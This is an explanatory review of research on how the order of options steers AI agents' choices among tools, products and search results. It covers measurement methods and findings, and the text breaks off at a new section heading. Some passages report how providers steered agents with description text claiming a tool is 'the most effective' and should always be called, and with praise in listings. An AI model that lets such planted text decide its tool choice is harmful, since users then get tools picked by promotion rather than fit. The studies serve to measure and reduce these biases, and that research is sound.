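# How the ordering of options can steer AI agents choosing among tools, products and search results

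## What does it mean for the order of a list to steer a choice?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as calling a software tool, filling a shopping cart or searching the web. Many of these actions require the agent to choose one or a few options from a list, such as weather services that supply the same forecast, brands of toothpaste that cost about the same, or links returned by a search engine. A position effect is a change in how often the agent picks an option, caused only by the option's place in the list. For example, if an agent picks a weather service 70% of the time when the service is listed first and 40% of the time when it is listed last, with the same request and wording, the position effect is 30 percentage points.

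In humans, order effects have the longest record of field study on ballots, where researchers have measured whether candidates win more votes when their names come first. Some jurisdictions rotate the names or draw the order by lot, so researchers can separate the effect of a candidate's place on the list from the candidate's appeal.

### From a catalogue to a pick

*BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divides how an agent selects a tool into three steps. First, a search component called a retriever draws a short list of relevant candidates from a database that may hold thousands. The program then inserts the candidates' descriptions into the model's input. Finally, the model works through the request and names one candidate. Products and search results reach an agent in much the same way, though the text differs.

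A language model takes text as a single sequence, so a list of options always has an order, even when nobody thought about it. The model chooses an option by naming it in its output. To choose a tool, the model outputs a structured call with the tool's name and the values to pass to it, and the surrounding program runs the call.

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that applications use to offer tools to language models. The program offering the tools is the server, and the application running the model is the host or client. The model can't see the code behind a tool. According to Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, it receives four things about each tool: the server's name, the tool's name, a description, and a schema of the parameters the tool accepts. Agents or their hosts often find tools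 in registries, which *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) describes as public directories where each provider writes the listing for its own tool.

Providers write the words in a tool list, but several parties can influence its order. Each MCP server orders its own tools, and a host that combines tools from several servers decides whose come first. The July 2026 release of the standard, announced in Model Context Protocol (2026), gave each server's list a deterministic order. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, servers should keep that order across requests as long as the set of tools stays the same. This saves computation, because the system can reuse earlier work when the start of a model's input repeats exactly. The rule doesn't specify which tool a server should list first, but whichever one it is will stay first from one request to the next.

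Large catalogues add a search step. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* describes a system in which the Claude model searches the catalogue, receives up to five matching tools by default, and selects from their full definitions. OpenAI's *Tool search* lets developers either have OpenAI run the search or run it in their own application. Either way, the tools it finds go at the end of the model's context, which is everything in the input so far, so the first tool in a list can sit thousands of words into the input. A tool that ranks sixth in a search for five never reaches the model, which is a greater disadvantage than a low place in the list. Strictly speaking, this is exclusion rather than a position effect, which arises only among the options that reach the model.

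Shopping agents mainly see products either as a screenshot of a web page or as a text list. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop that can supply both. In the web version, the agent opens the shop and takes a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four, and the model has to pick one that would suit a typical person. In the text version, the model receives a ranked list of product records. A poster of the same title by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues shows part of such a record, with a price of 12.96, a rating of 4.7, 47,933 reviews, and fields for whether the product is sponsored or carries the shop's "overall pick" badge. A product's position in the text list is a single number, but its position in the grid has a row and a column, so "first" could mean the top row, the left column or the top-left corner.

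The shop normally sets the order of its own page, weighing relevance, sales and paid placement. An assistant can also compile its own list. OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* describes product results that ChatGPT selects, and states that these are not ads.

With web search, the search engine supplies the initial ranking. The developer's program may then trim or re-rank the results before any text reaches the model, or it may give the model passages to work from. The choice is also less clear-cut than with tools, because an agent can open four pages out of ten and rely on two. A result's position can affect whether the agent opens it and, if so, whether it shapes the answer. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) makes a similar distinction for shopping agents, treating inspection of a listing and the final choice as separate outcomes. A study that records only the final pick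 cannot show which stage the order affected.

### Primacy, recency and the first-slot gap

Primacy is a tendency to choose options listed first, and recency is a tendency to choose those listed last. An agent can also favour the middle of a list or one column of a grid, which neither term covers.

For a choice between two options, the simplest measure is the first-slot gap, which is the share of picks going to the first slot minus the share going to the second, in percentage points. A positive gap indicates primacy, and a negative gap indicates recency. Wang scores pairs of tools this way.

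Suppose two tools are identical, but the first-listed one leads by 72 percentage points. Their shares must add up to 100%, so the first gets (100 + 72) / 2 = 86% of the picks and the second gets (100 − 72) / 2 = 14%. The first is picked about six times as often as the second. Each would have had 50% with no position effect, so position alone has moved 36 picks in every hundred from one provider to the other, half of what the gap might suggest.

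### Why a popular top slot proves nothing by itself

Shops, registries and search engines try to put good options at the top. If buyers or agents mostly take the top option, they may be following the order, or they may be choosing it for the quality that put it there. Economists call such a ranking endogenous because it depends on the same merits that drive the choice.

Comparing how often an agent picks each slot can be misleading. Suppose a registry lists two tools and puts the better one first 80% of the time, and an agent ignores order and always picks the better tool. The first slot will get 80% of the picks and the second 20%, a gap of 60 points, even though position has no effect on the agent's choices. More data of the same kind would only measure that gap more precisely.

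Varying the order for reasons unrelated to quality helps separate the effect of position from the effect of quality. In *The Power of Rankings*, Ursu (2018) could do this for human shoppers because the travel site Expedia had run a field experiment that varied its rankings. This is easier for researchers who study agents, because they can put together the list themselves and ask the same question again in a different order.

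Counterbalancing means showing each option equally often in each position. With two options, this takes two runs per request, one in each order, and Wang does this for every trial. Suppose an agent picks tool A in 95% of runs when A comes first and in 60% when A comes second. It then picks tool B in 40% of runs when B comes first and in 5% when B comes second. The first position averages (95 + 40) / 2 = 67.5% and the second 32.5%, a gap of 35 points. Averaging over both orders cancels out A's greater appeal. As long as every run ends in one pick, the gap equals the gain from moving either tool from second place to first, which here is 95 − 60 for A and 40 − 5 for B.

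Full counterbalancing takes many more trials as lists get longer, since even five tools have 120 possible orders. Blankenstein and colleagues use five of these, rotating a fixed list so that each tool comes first once, and Li and colleagues also rotate their candidates. Rotation puts each option in every position equally often, but it mostly keeps the same neighbours. If B comes right after A in the original list, it does so in four of the five rotations. If an option benefits from being next to a weak one, rotation would leave that benefit in the results. Allouah and colleagues instead shuffle the eight products at random for each trial. This varies the neighbours too, but it balances positions only on average, so it needs enough trials for chance imbalances to even out.

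Another approach is to offer the agent copies of the same option, so that it has only their order to go by. Two tools in one list still need different names, though, and a model may prefer one name, so the copies also have to swap places.

### The conditional logit model

Counterbalanced shares reveal whether place matters. To compare its pull with that of a lower price or a better description, researchers need a common scale, and both Allouah and colleagues and Li and colleagues use the conditional logit for this. The model gives every option a score, adds a bonus for the place where the option stands, and turns the totals into probabilities:

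Pᵢ = exp(vᵢ + bᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ + bⱼ)

Here Pᵢ is the probability that the chooser picks option i, vᵢ is the option's own score, and bᵢ is the bonus it gets from its place in the list. Exp raises e, about 2.718, to the given power, and the sum in the denominator covers all the options.

Suppose a list contains eight identical products. Their scores are equal, so without any bonus each has a 1/8, or 12.5%, chance of being chosen. If one slot carries a bonus of 1.0, the product there counts for exp(1.0) = 2.718, while each of the other seven counts for exp(0) = 1. Its chance more than doubles to 2.718 / (2.718 + 7), or about 28%, even though the product and its price are unchanged. The chance for each of the others falls to about 10.3%.

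The same formula links the bonus to the first-slot gap. If an agent picks the first of two identical tools 86% of the time and the second 14%, the first slot's bonus is ln(86/14), or about 1.8.

The same bonus moves more picks when the options are close in score. Between two equal options, a bonus of 1.0 for the first slot produces a split of 73% to 27%. If one option's own score is 5 points higher, it gets 99.8% of picks from the first slot and 98.2% from the second, so the gap shrinks to under two points. A small gap may therefore mean that an agent is insensitive to order, or only that one option was so much better that order could barely change the choice. An experiment with near-identical options and one with a clear winner can correctly report very different gaps for the same agent.

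Only the differences between bonuses matter, because adding 1.0 to every bonus would not change any probability. Researchers therefore set the bonus for one place to zero and measure the rest against it. Li and colleagues use the last place in the list. Allouah and colleagues add a row term and a column term to get the bonus for each cell in their grid, and set the terms for the bottom row and the fourth column to zero. Their scores also include the price, the rating, the number of reviews and any badges.

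Price and position both contribute to the same score, so the model gives a price equivalent for each position, which is the price increase that would cancel its advantage. Allouah and colleagues use the logarithm of price. If a better position adds b to the score and the weight on log price is −c, a seller who moves there can raise the price by a fraction exp(b/c) − 1 before losing the advantage. With illustrative values of b = 1.0 and c = 2, this is about 65%.

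The model assumes that the odds between any two options stay the same whatever else is on the list, which can fail when the list contains near-duplicates. It also can't fit an agent that picks the first position in every trial, because no finite bonus matches that data. Li and colleagues mark such cases and also report how often each position is chosen, which can be compared with an even share of 1/m for m options.

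### Total variation distance

A first-slot gap has no obvious counterpart for five tools. Blankenstein and colleagues use the total variation distance, which measures how far the picks depart from an even spread:

δ = ½ Σₖ |Pₖ − 1/K|

K is the number of places and Pₖ is the share of picks going to place k. Suppose that, over a counterbalanced set of trials with three options, the first place gets 60% of the picks, the second 30% and the third 10%. An even share would be 33.3%. The three shares differ from it by 26.7, 3.3 and 23.3 points, which add up to 53.3. Half of that is 26.7 points, so δ = 0.267, meaning that 26.7% of the picks would have to move to another place to make the spread even. The sum is halved because it counts each misplaced pick twice, once in the place that has too many and once in the place that has too few.

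The score δ is zero when choices are spread evenly and reaches its maximum of 1 − 1/K when every choice goes to one position. The maximum is 0.667 for three options and 0.8 for five, so raw scores from lists of different lengths are not directly comparable. With two options, δ divided by its maximum of 0.5 equals the size of the first-slot gap. For example, shares of 86% and 14% give δ = 0.36, which is 72% of the maximum.

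Blankenstein and colleagues apply the formula once to places and once to providers, and an agent can score high on one and zero on the other. Suppose a list of five tools is rotated so that each provider appears in each place equally often. An agent that always takes the first tool scores 0.8 for place and zero for provider, while one that always takes the same provider scores the reverse.

Unlike the first-slot gap, the distance has no sign. Shares of 10%, 30% and 60% describe recency, but they also give 0.267, the same distance as the earlier example of primacy. Because departures in either direction add to the distance, a small number of trials will usually produce a score above zero by chance, even for an agent with no preference for any position.

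## Do agents favour tools by their place in the list?

Most of the agents that researchers have tested favour tools by their place in the list when several tools could do the same job and the listings give little reason to choose between them. They usually pick the tool listed first, in some tests every time, though in a few tests they have favoured the second instead. The preference shrinks or disappears once a listing shows that one tool fits the request better.

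### Two copies of the same tool

Early work tested whether tool order affected how well agents completed their tasks. *What Affects the Stability of Tool Learning?* (2024) reports that when researchers shuffled the tools, an open DeepSeek model's success rate on one set of tasks fell from 41% to 27%, while GPT-3.5's changed by only about three points. But success rates can miss a position effect. If an agent switches from one weather service to an equivalent one because the list was reordered, it still answers the question, so its success rate doesn't change.

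In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested which of two equivalent tools a model would call. They used requests from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of whether models call tools correctly. Each request came with one suitable tool, and they added a copy with the same description and parameters. GPT-4.1 made a correct call to the tool listed first in 80.2% of cases and to the one listed second in 13.6%. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the figures were 76.7% and zero.

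The models could call both copies, so the second copy's figure overstates how often they chose it over the first. GPT-4.1 used at least one copy correctly in 81.0% of cases, only 0.8 points above the rate for the first copy. Nearly all of the second copy's 13.6% therefore came from cases where the model had called both. The copies' names ended in 1 or 2, so a preference for the lower number may also have added to the gap.

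Faghih and colleagues were mainly interested in wording, so in their other experiments they ran every request in both orders. In one, they added a sentence to one copy's description, claiming that it was the most effective function for the purpose and should be called whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used that copy in 78.3% of cases and the plain one in 10.5%. Since the plain copy came first half the time, GPT-4.1 can't have used it in more than 21% of the cases where it came first. Without the added sentence, GPT-4.1 had used the first copy in 80.2% of cases.

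In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang also measured the gap between identical listings, this time swapping the tools' names as well as their places. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, had to call exactly one of two tools. Wang fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. Both models had a first-slot gap of about 72 percentage points, with 95% intervals of 66 to 78 for nano and 62 to 82 for mini.

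Those figures come from 11 kinds of task for nano and three for mini. Wang had set aside three more kinds (code execution, data analysis and restaurant lookup) and ran them only after locking the analysis. On these, the gap was 65 points for nano and 35 for mini, which was tested on only two of them. The mini estimate is rough, with an interval from 18 to 53, but it suggests that a model can be much less sensitive to order on some subjects than on others.

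### Five real providers

Testing identical copies of a tool isolates the effect of order, but real providers write their own descriptions. So Blankenstein and colleagues built their test from real services on RapidAPI, a marketplace where developers sell access to their software. They grouped services with similar descriptions, asked GPT-4 to flag any that couldn't do the same task as the rest, and checked the groups by hand. This left 10 groups of five interchangeable tools, for jobs such as weather forecasting and translation. Each group had 100 requests that all five tools could answer.

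The models wrote brief reasoning and then called at most one tool. With five rotations of each list, every group produced 500 picks per run, and the researchers did three runs. The table gives each model's average total variation distance for places (the position score) and for providers (the provider score). The maximum for both is 0.8.

| Model | Position score | Most that any one place can have received | Provider score |
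|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.17 | 37% | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.31 | 51% | 0.37 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.33 | 53% | 0.37 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.34 | 54% | 0.32 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.39 | 59% | 0.28 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.42 | 62% | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.50 | 70% | 0.25 |

The third column adds the position score to the even share of 20%, which gives the largest share any one place could have. A place reaches that ceiling only if every other place gets 20% or less. Blankenstein and colleagues report that the models favoured tools listed earlier. Chance can't explain scores this large, because with 500 independent picks and no position effect, the expected score would be about 0.04.

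Position mattered most in groups where no provider was a clear favourite. Most combinations of model and group had a high score for either provider or position and a low score for the other, although a few were high on both. This pattern is partly arithmetic, because a strong favourite leaves few picks that position could change. The result therefore doesn't show that a model becomes more sensitive to order when it has no favourite.

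Some of the follow-up tests used only the average of the two scores. For GPT-3.5, that average fell from about 0.35 to 0.285 as the researchers raised the temperature from 0 to 2, which makes a model's output more random. The average was also lower for larger Qwen3 models than for smaller ones. But larger models don't always score lower. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp has a higher position score than the far smaller ToolLLaMA, which has 7 billion parameters.

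The researchers also cut the sentiment analysis group to two, three or four tools and tested Qwen3 235B on each version. Position effects didn't steadily grow or shrink with list length. With two tools, the result depended heavily on which two were left.

### What outweighs a tool's place

In Wang's results for GPT-5.4-nano, the gap closed as the listings became more informative. It was 72 points when the listings were identical. It fell to 47 points when they described the same function and differed only in neutral filler, with a tool getting 76% of the picks when listed first and 29% when listed second. It was zero when one tool couldn't cover the request. For example, when a request asked for the weather in Nairobi and one of the two tools covered only the United States, Nano chose the tool with worldwide coverage every time, whether it was listed first or second.

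Wang chose this breakdown after seeing the data, and the evidence is weakest for the middle step, the filler listings. GPT-5.4-mini's gap was 78 points with filler listings, no smaller than with identical ones. On the three tasks held back until the end, nano's gap with filler listings was only 5 points, and the interval included zero. Both models had a gap of zero on all the tasks with a coverage limit.

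Li and colleagues studied the question for MCP tools, using the listings of 367,174 tools in five registries. Tools that do the same thing often have the same name but take different parameters. For example, the 169 listings named "send_email" used 78 different sets of parameters. To test which differences matter, the researchers wrote versions of a tool that differed in only one respect: the server's name, the tool's name, the description or the parameters. They used a random two-letter suffix in the server's name to tell the candidates apart.

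The tests ran in August and September 2026 on GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus, with five tasks of 50 requests each. In one comparison, the models had to place an order with one of two tools that differed only in the server's name or the tool's name. All five models took the first tool in 92% to 100% of trials, a first-slot gap of 84 to 100 points. When one tool had a fuller description, Claude and Qwen still took the first tool every time, but Gemini took the better-described tool in 81% of trials.

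Parameters had a stronger effect. One version of the order tool took the customer, item and quantity as three separate fields, while the other wrapped them in a single object. GPT-5.4 mini chose the version with separate fields in 97% of trials and the first-listed tool in 51%. Together, these figures mean that it chose separate fields in 98% of trials when that version was listed first and 96% when it was listed second, so the gap between positions had shrunk to 2 points.

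This didn't happen in every model. Claude chose the version with separate fields in 76% of trials, so it must have chosen it at least 52% of the time when it was listed second. Gemini chose it in only 44% of trials, and Qwen kept choosing the first tool every time.

The name of an input field can affect which tool an agent chooses. In an experiment with email tools, Li and colleagues renamed the recipient field from "to" to "recipient_id", and the models picked the renamed tool in only 1% to 10% of trials. When the field was renamed "receiver" instead, they picked the tool in 35% to 51% of trials, even though that word never appeared in the requests. The requests supplied an email address, and "recipient_id" looks like a field for an internal identifier. When the researchers gave both fields the same written explanation, the penalty largely disappeared. The models were apparently using the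 fields to judge whether each tool suited the information they had.

To weigh such preferences against position, the researchers ran an email experiment where the two tools differed in all four respects at once. On the conditional logit scale, better parameter names were worth 3.92 for GPT-5.4 mini, 4.16 for Gemini and 4.50 for DeepSeek. Being listed first was worth between 0.71 and 2.46 in the four models with precise estimates. A tool with a parameter advantage of 3.92 would still lead a rival with the largest of those position bonuses by 1.46, and would get about 81% of the picks despite being listed second.

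Position bias weakened most clearly when the request included a requirement that only one tool could meet. Li and colleagues offered two email tools, one of which had an optional field for copying in another person. When the request didn't mention a copy, the models chose the first-listed tool in 81% to 100% of trials. When it did, all five models chose the tool with the copy field in every valid trial, even when it was listed second.

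But a misleading name could undo this. When the tool with the extra field also used "recipient_id", three of the five models chose it in only 53% to 67% of trials. In the other trials, they chose a tool that couldn't send the copy.

Praise can also overcome a low place in the list, at least in some models. In Wang's study, a praised tool in the second slot got 98% of nano's picks, compared with 76% for a plain tool in the first. For mini, the shares were about equal, at 82% and 86%. Neither praise nor place reflects how well a tool works, so an agent that ignores order in such a case isn't necessarily choosing well.

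### The same model can lean either way

Wang first ran an exploratory study with more models than the main one. When both listings were neutral, GPT-5.4-mini took the first tool in 97% of trials, OpenAI's o4-mini in 86%, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.4-nano in 80% each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took it in only 21%, a first-slot gap of −59 points.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second-listed tool in Wang's study, but it took the first order-placing tool in every trial when Li and colleagues varied only the names. The two studies used different tasks and tool names. Wang also required a call and set the temperature to zero, whereas Li and colleagues let the model decide whether to call a tool and left the temperature at its default. No experiment has changed these things one at a time, so the cause of the reversal is unknown. The subject of the request may have contributed. In trials where one listing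 contained sales language, Claude took the second-listed tool 74% of the time overall, but it chose the two positions about equally often on two of the five tasks.

In Wang's study, GPT-5.4-nano favoured the first tool when the two listings were identical, but the second when the tools had different numerical limits. In one example of the latter, the request was to email 120 people, and one tool could email 3 at once while the other could email 500. The listing for the tool with the lower limit also included praise. Nano picked the capable tool in 85% of trials when it was listed second and in about 14% when it was listed first, a gap of −71 points. With identical listings, the gap was +72. One of the remedies Wang tested, showing the limits in separate fields without the sales text, reduced the −71 gap to −20.

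These reversals are hard to explain if each model gives the first tool in the list a fixed bonus. A conditional logit can estimate the bonus for one set of listings, but in another set the bonus may differ or even become a penalty. A developer who measured an agent's position bias on weather tools and applied the same correction everywhere could make its choice of email tools worse.

### How far the tests resemble working agents

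The largest gaps come from rather artificial choices. Wang's models had to call exactly one tool, using at most 64 tokens (roughly 50 words). A working agent could call both tools, ask the user, or decide that neither is suitable. But the requirement to call a tool probably doesn't produce the effect. Li and colleagues let the model decide whether to call a tool and still found gaps of 84 points or more. Failed requests and missing calls accounted for at most 1.3% of trials in any configuration.

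The limit on reasoning is harder to dismiss. Li and colleagues switched off extended reasoning where the model allowed it and set it to the minimum for Gemini. With more reasoning, a model might identify two tools as equivalent, but it would still have to pick one. The available evidence suggests that a little reasoning isn't enough to remove the effect of position. Blankenstein and colleagues asked for a short chain of reasoning before each pick and found position effects in all seven models. Wang's exploratory study included o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering, and found a gap of 73 points for that model. None of these studies compared the same model with long reasoning switched on and off.

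None of these experiments included the most capable models available at the end of 2026. Most used small or mid-sized models, which are cheaper to run thousands of times. The models that Li and colleagues tested in the summer of 2026 still took the first of two near-identical tools almost every time, so the results don't show the effect fading as models improve. The results also show models putting a stated requirement ahead of list order. A stronger model may recognise such requirements more often, which would help when one tool is better but not when the tools are equally good.

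These tests also stop at the first call, so the agent has no chance to try another tool if the first fails or returns a poor result. And the models behind a commercial service can change without notice. Blankenstein and colleagues had to repeat their DeepSeek runs after the company updated the model partway through the experiment.

One test did use software that runs working coding agents, namely OpenCode and OpenAI's Agents SDK. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026), a study of whether models steer the code they write towards their makers' products, moved the option affiliated with the model's maker to different places in a list in one experiment. In OpenCode, agents chose the maker's products 67.3% of the time when that option came first, 32.7% when it was in the middle and 30.2% when it came last. In the Agents SDK, the figures were 53.1% for first and 26.5% for last.

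These agents were choosing products to build with, not tools to call, but the setting is closer to ordinary use than a forced choice between copies. The options were real alternatives that a model may know something about, yet moving one from last to first roughly doubled its share. The middle was only 2.5 points better than the end, so nearly all of the gain came from reaching the top.

Position effects can also be weak in a long list. In an experiment in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), models chose from 48 songs in random order. When choosing independently, most models spread their picks almost evenly across the 48 positions. Order may have had little effect because songs differ more from one another than near-identical tools do, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that explanation.

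None of these studies measured how often a working agent's list contains two tools for the same job. The registries contain many near-duplicates, such as the 288 distinct listings Li and colleagues counted for tools that send email. But a user who has connected one email account will usually have only one email tool, in which case order can't affect which email tool the agent picks.

### How host programs order their tools

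When an agent does have two such tools, the program that assembles the list sets their order. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives an example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The list starts with Codex's own tools for running commands and keeping a plan, followed by OpenAI's web search, and ends with a weather tool from an MCP server the user added. If the user also added a search tool from another company, this layout would put it after OpenAI's.

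For a while, Codex's MCP tools could accidentally change places from one turn of a conversation to the next, because Codex kept the servers in a data structure that doesn't preserve order. This would have spread any position effect over several tools, but it also prevented the system from reusing its earlier work on the start of the prompt. Bolin describes the inconsistent order as a bug, which OpenAI fixed by sorting the tools by name in the code change *Fix cache hit rate by making MCP tools order deterministic*.

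Sorting tools by name makes their order predictable but unrelated to quality. The order can also depend on the server's label. Two servers can each offer a tool called "search", so Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) advises programs that combine servers to tell such tools apart, for instance by putting a server identifier in front of the name. Codex does this, listing the weather tool in Bolin's example as "mcp__weather__get-forecast". When a program sorts names of this form, all the tools from a server labelled "acme" come before those from one labelled "weather", whatever the tools are called.

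## Do shopping agents favour products by their place on the page, or offers that arrive first?

Shopping agents do both. In most experiments, moving a product changes how often agents buy it, although the favoured place varies with the model and the layout. Estimates of the monetary value of a good place range from about 1% of a product's price to more than 100%. In a simulated market where businesses replied to enquiries with offers, agents took the first offer they received in 60% to 100% of cases.

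### Eight products in a grid

Products usually give an agent more to compare than near-identical tools do, because each listing shows a price, a rating and a number of reviews. Allouah and colleagues tested whether position still matters when all of these vary at once. They stocked their mock shop, ACES, with real Amazon listings in eight categories, from toilet paper to washing machines. For each category they generated 500 versions of the page. In each version they shuffled the eight products, randomly changed their prices, ratings and review counts, and randomly assigned three kinds of badge: "sponsored", the shop's "overall pick", and a notice that only a few items remained.

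In August 2025, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each made between 3,700 and 4,000 usable choices. In the conditional logit, the top row's bonus over the bottom row was 1.224 for Claude, 1.045 for GPT-4.1 and 0.344 for Gemini. If all eight products were identical, a bonus of b would make each place in the top row e^b times as likely to be picked as the place directly below it, so the top row would get e^b / (e^b + 1) of the picks. For Claude, e^1.224 is 3.40, so the top row would get 3.40 / 4.40, or 77%, compared with 50% for an agent that ignored position.

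The table shows these shares and the best and worst places in the grid according to the same estimates. An even split would give each place 12.5%.

| Model | Top row's share | Best place | Worst place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | Top row, second column (27%) | Bottom row, first column (3%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | Top row, first column (37%) | Bottom row, third column (4%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | Top row, third column (20%) | Bottom row, second column (6%) |

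All three models favour the top row, but they differ in which columns they favour. GPT-4.1 picks the product in the top-left corner 37% of the time, while Claude picks it only 11% of the time, slightly less than an even share. Gemini picks the third product in the bottom row a little more often than the one in the top-left corner. A shop therefore can't put a product in a position that is best for every agent.

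The statistical model adds the row and column bonuses together, so its estimates for individual positions can't reflect an extra preference for one particular corner.

A place in the top row helped a product as much as an extra quarter of a star in its rating with Claude, an eighth with GPT-4.1 and about a sixteenth with Gemini. It also helped more than the "overall pick" badge with Claude and GPT-4.1, but with Gemini the badge helped more than five times as much as the top row.

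These preferences can change when a company updates its model. During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The row bonus rose from −0.071 to 0.586, which raises the top row's share from 48% to 64%. This is technically a reversal, but the preview version had almost no preference between the rows.

When the researchers repeated the main experiment in late September, the row bonus for Gemini's official release had risen from 0.344 to 0.659, while those for Claude and GPT-4.1 had barely changed.

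### The same products as a text list

Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ranked text list instead of screenshots to test whether the row effect came from the way models read images. The position effects remained. With eight identical products, their estimates imply that Claude would choose the first 30% of the time and the last 4%, with the share falling at every step down the list. GPT-4.1 would choose the first 27% of the time and each of the others between 8% and 13%.

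Gemini chose the third product most often, 22% of the time. The researchers ran only 100 trials per category for Gemini, compared with 500 for the other two, so its results are less precise. It chose the first product more often than the last, but that difference could be due to chance.

In the text version of ACES, the model had to answer with the product's number, which was the same as its place in the list, so a preference for low numbers would look like a position effect. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026), a study of models choosing from pictures of store shelves, varies labels and positions separately to distinguish the two preferences. The similar results from screenshots and text in ACES make it unlikely that numbering explains everything, but it could have contributed to the text results.

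### What is the top row worth in money?

The row bonuses and the models' price coefficients give these price equivalents for the top row:

- Claude Sonnet 4: e^(1.224/1.623) = 2.13, an increase of 113%
- GPT-4.1: e^(1.045/1.612) = 1.91, an increase of 91%
- Gemini 2.5 Flash: e^(0.344/2.190) = 1.17, an increase of 17%

By this estimate, Claude would buy a tube of toothpaste just as often at about $21 in the top row as at $10 in the bottom row. In the text list, being first instead of last offset a price increase of 118% for Claude and 58% for GPT-4.1.

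A more recent experiment, reported in *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026), produced far smaller figures. The researchers showed models two text descriptions of products, labelled "Left" and "Right", and asked which they would recommend. To test the effect of position, they used identical products with no marketing claims, raised the price of one in steps, and recorded when the first-listed product lost its lead.

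| Model | Price premium that cancels the first slot's advantage |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.0% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 80% or more |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% or more |

The last two models barely reacted to price, so no premium in the tested range could outweigh their preference for the first slot. The top four responded most strongly to price, so the first slot was worth little to them in money. Still, when prices were equal, all seven models, even the top four, chose the first product almost every time. A first-slot gap of nearly 100 points can therefore be equivalent to a price difference of only 1%.

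Buecheler and colleagues also tested a September 2026 version of Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. When two identical products had the same price, Jev chose the first in every trial, but pricing the first about 1% higher was enough to cancel this advantage.

For a third estimate, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, asked twelve models to recommend one of five fictional hotels with random prices, ratings and other features. On average across the models, being listed first gained a hotel about three extra recommendations in every hundred. That was the same effect as cutting its price by about $12 a night, or 6% of the average price of $189. For one model, the advantage was about ten times larger. The models didn't mention the hotel's place in the list when they explained their recommendations.

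### How 1% and 113% can both be right

A price equivalent depends on how strongly the agent favours a position and how strongly it avoids higher prices. If an agent cares less about price, the same preference for the top row equates to a larger price difference.

In the test by Buecheler and colleagues, price was the only difference between the products, so paying more brought no benefit, and GPT-4o chose a product priced 2% higher in only 2% of trials. But in ACES, a more expensive product could also have a better rating or a better-known brand. There, a 1% price rise reduced a typical product's sales to Claude or GPT-4.1 by only about 1.6%, which Allouah and colleagues note is close to estimates for human shoppers.

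Another test in the ACES shop supports this explanation. The researchers showed agents eight listings that were identical except that one was 1% cheaper. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the cheaper one in 99.5% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 99% and GPT-4.1 in about 91%. If the estimates from the main experiment applied here, a 1% discount would hardly matter, and the discounted product would get only about 38% of GPT-4.1's picks even in the corner that model favours most. The agents evidently treat price differently when nothing else separates the products, so the doubling-of-price figure can't apply to identical goods.

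When the instructions said that the user was price-sensitive, the top row's price equivalent fell to about 11% for Claude and 7% for GPT-4.1, and Gemini developed a slight preference for the bottom row. The instructions also told the agents to ignore position, but that request alone had changed little. Most of the fall came from the agents' stronger response to price, although the row bonus also shrank by roughly half for Claude and GPT-4.1.

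By contrast, Buecheler and colleagues found that the first slot mattered more when they made matched products less alike. They added a sentence such as "Recommended by audio experts" to one of two pairs of headphones. GPT-4o would accept a premium of 25.7% for the recommended pair if it came first, but only 13.1% if it came second. The first slot raises the premium when the recommended pair is first and lowers it when the other pair is first, so the slot is worth about half the difference, or 6.3%. It was worth 1.0% without any marketing sentence, and from 1.2% to about 3% with the other sentences that allow the same calculation.

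Jev showed a larger change. When a product was described as the top seller, chosen by over 100,000 customers, Jev still preferred it at a 26% premium if it came first. If it came second, a 4.2% premium was enough to cancel the claim's effect. By the same calculation, the first slot was worth at least 10.9%, compared with about 1% for products without a claim.

The remaining gap between the experiments probably has several causes. They had no models in common, and Buecheler and colleagues asked for a one-word answer, whereas the ACES agents in the screenshot version had to explain their choice. Images may matter too. In a small follow-up, Buecheler and colleagues gave a model the two products as a screenshot. It chose the first product in every trial when prices were equal, and in 78% of trials, averaged over both orders, when one product cost 30% more.

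That average means the model chose the first product at least 56% of the time when it was more expensive, even if it always chose it when it was cheaper. The first slot could therefore have been worth more than 30%. The more expensive product also had a more attractive photo, which may account for part of this effect. But images can't be the whole explanation, because ACES also produced large price equivalents with a text list.

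The hotel study is harder to explain only by how much the products differ. Baig and colleagues varied seven features of each hotel, yet their average price equivalent was only 6%. They tested some older and smaller models, and most of their estimate comes from models that Allouah and colleagues didn't test.

The ACES figures also rely on extrapolation, because the experiment changed most prices by less than a third. The doubling therefore comes mainly from the formula rather than from agents choosing products at twice their usual price. For the same item from several sellers, the first slot seems to be worth only a few percent to agents that pay attention to price. For products that differ in many ways, it can be worth considerably more, but how much more is uncertain.

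### When an agent reads one product page after another

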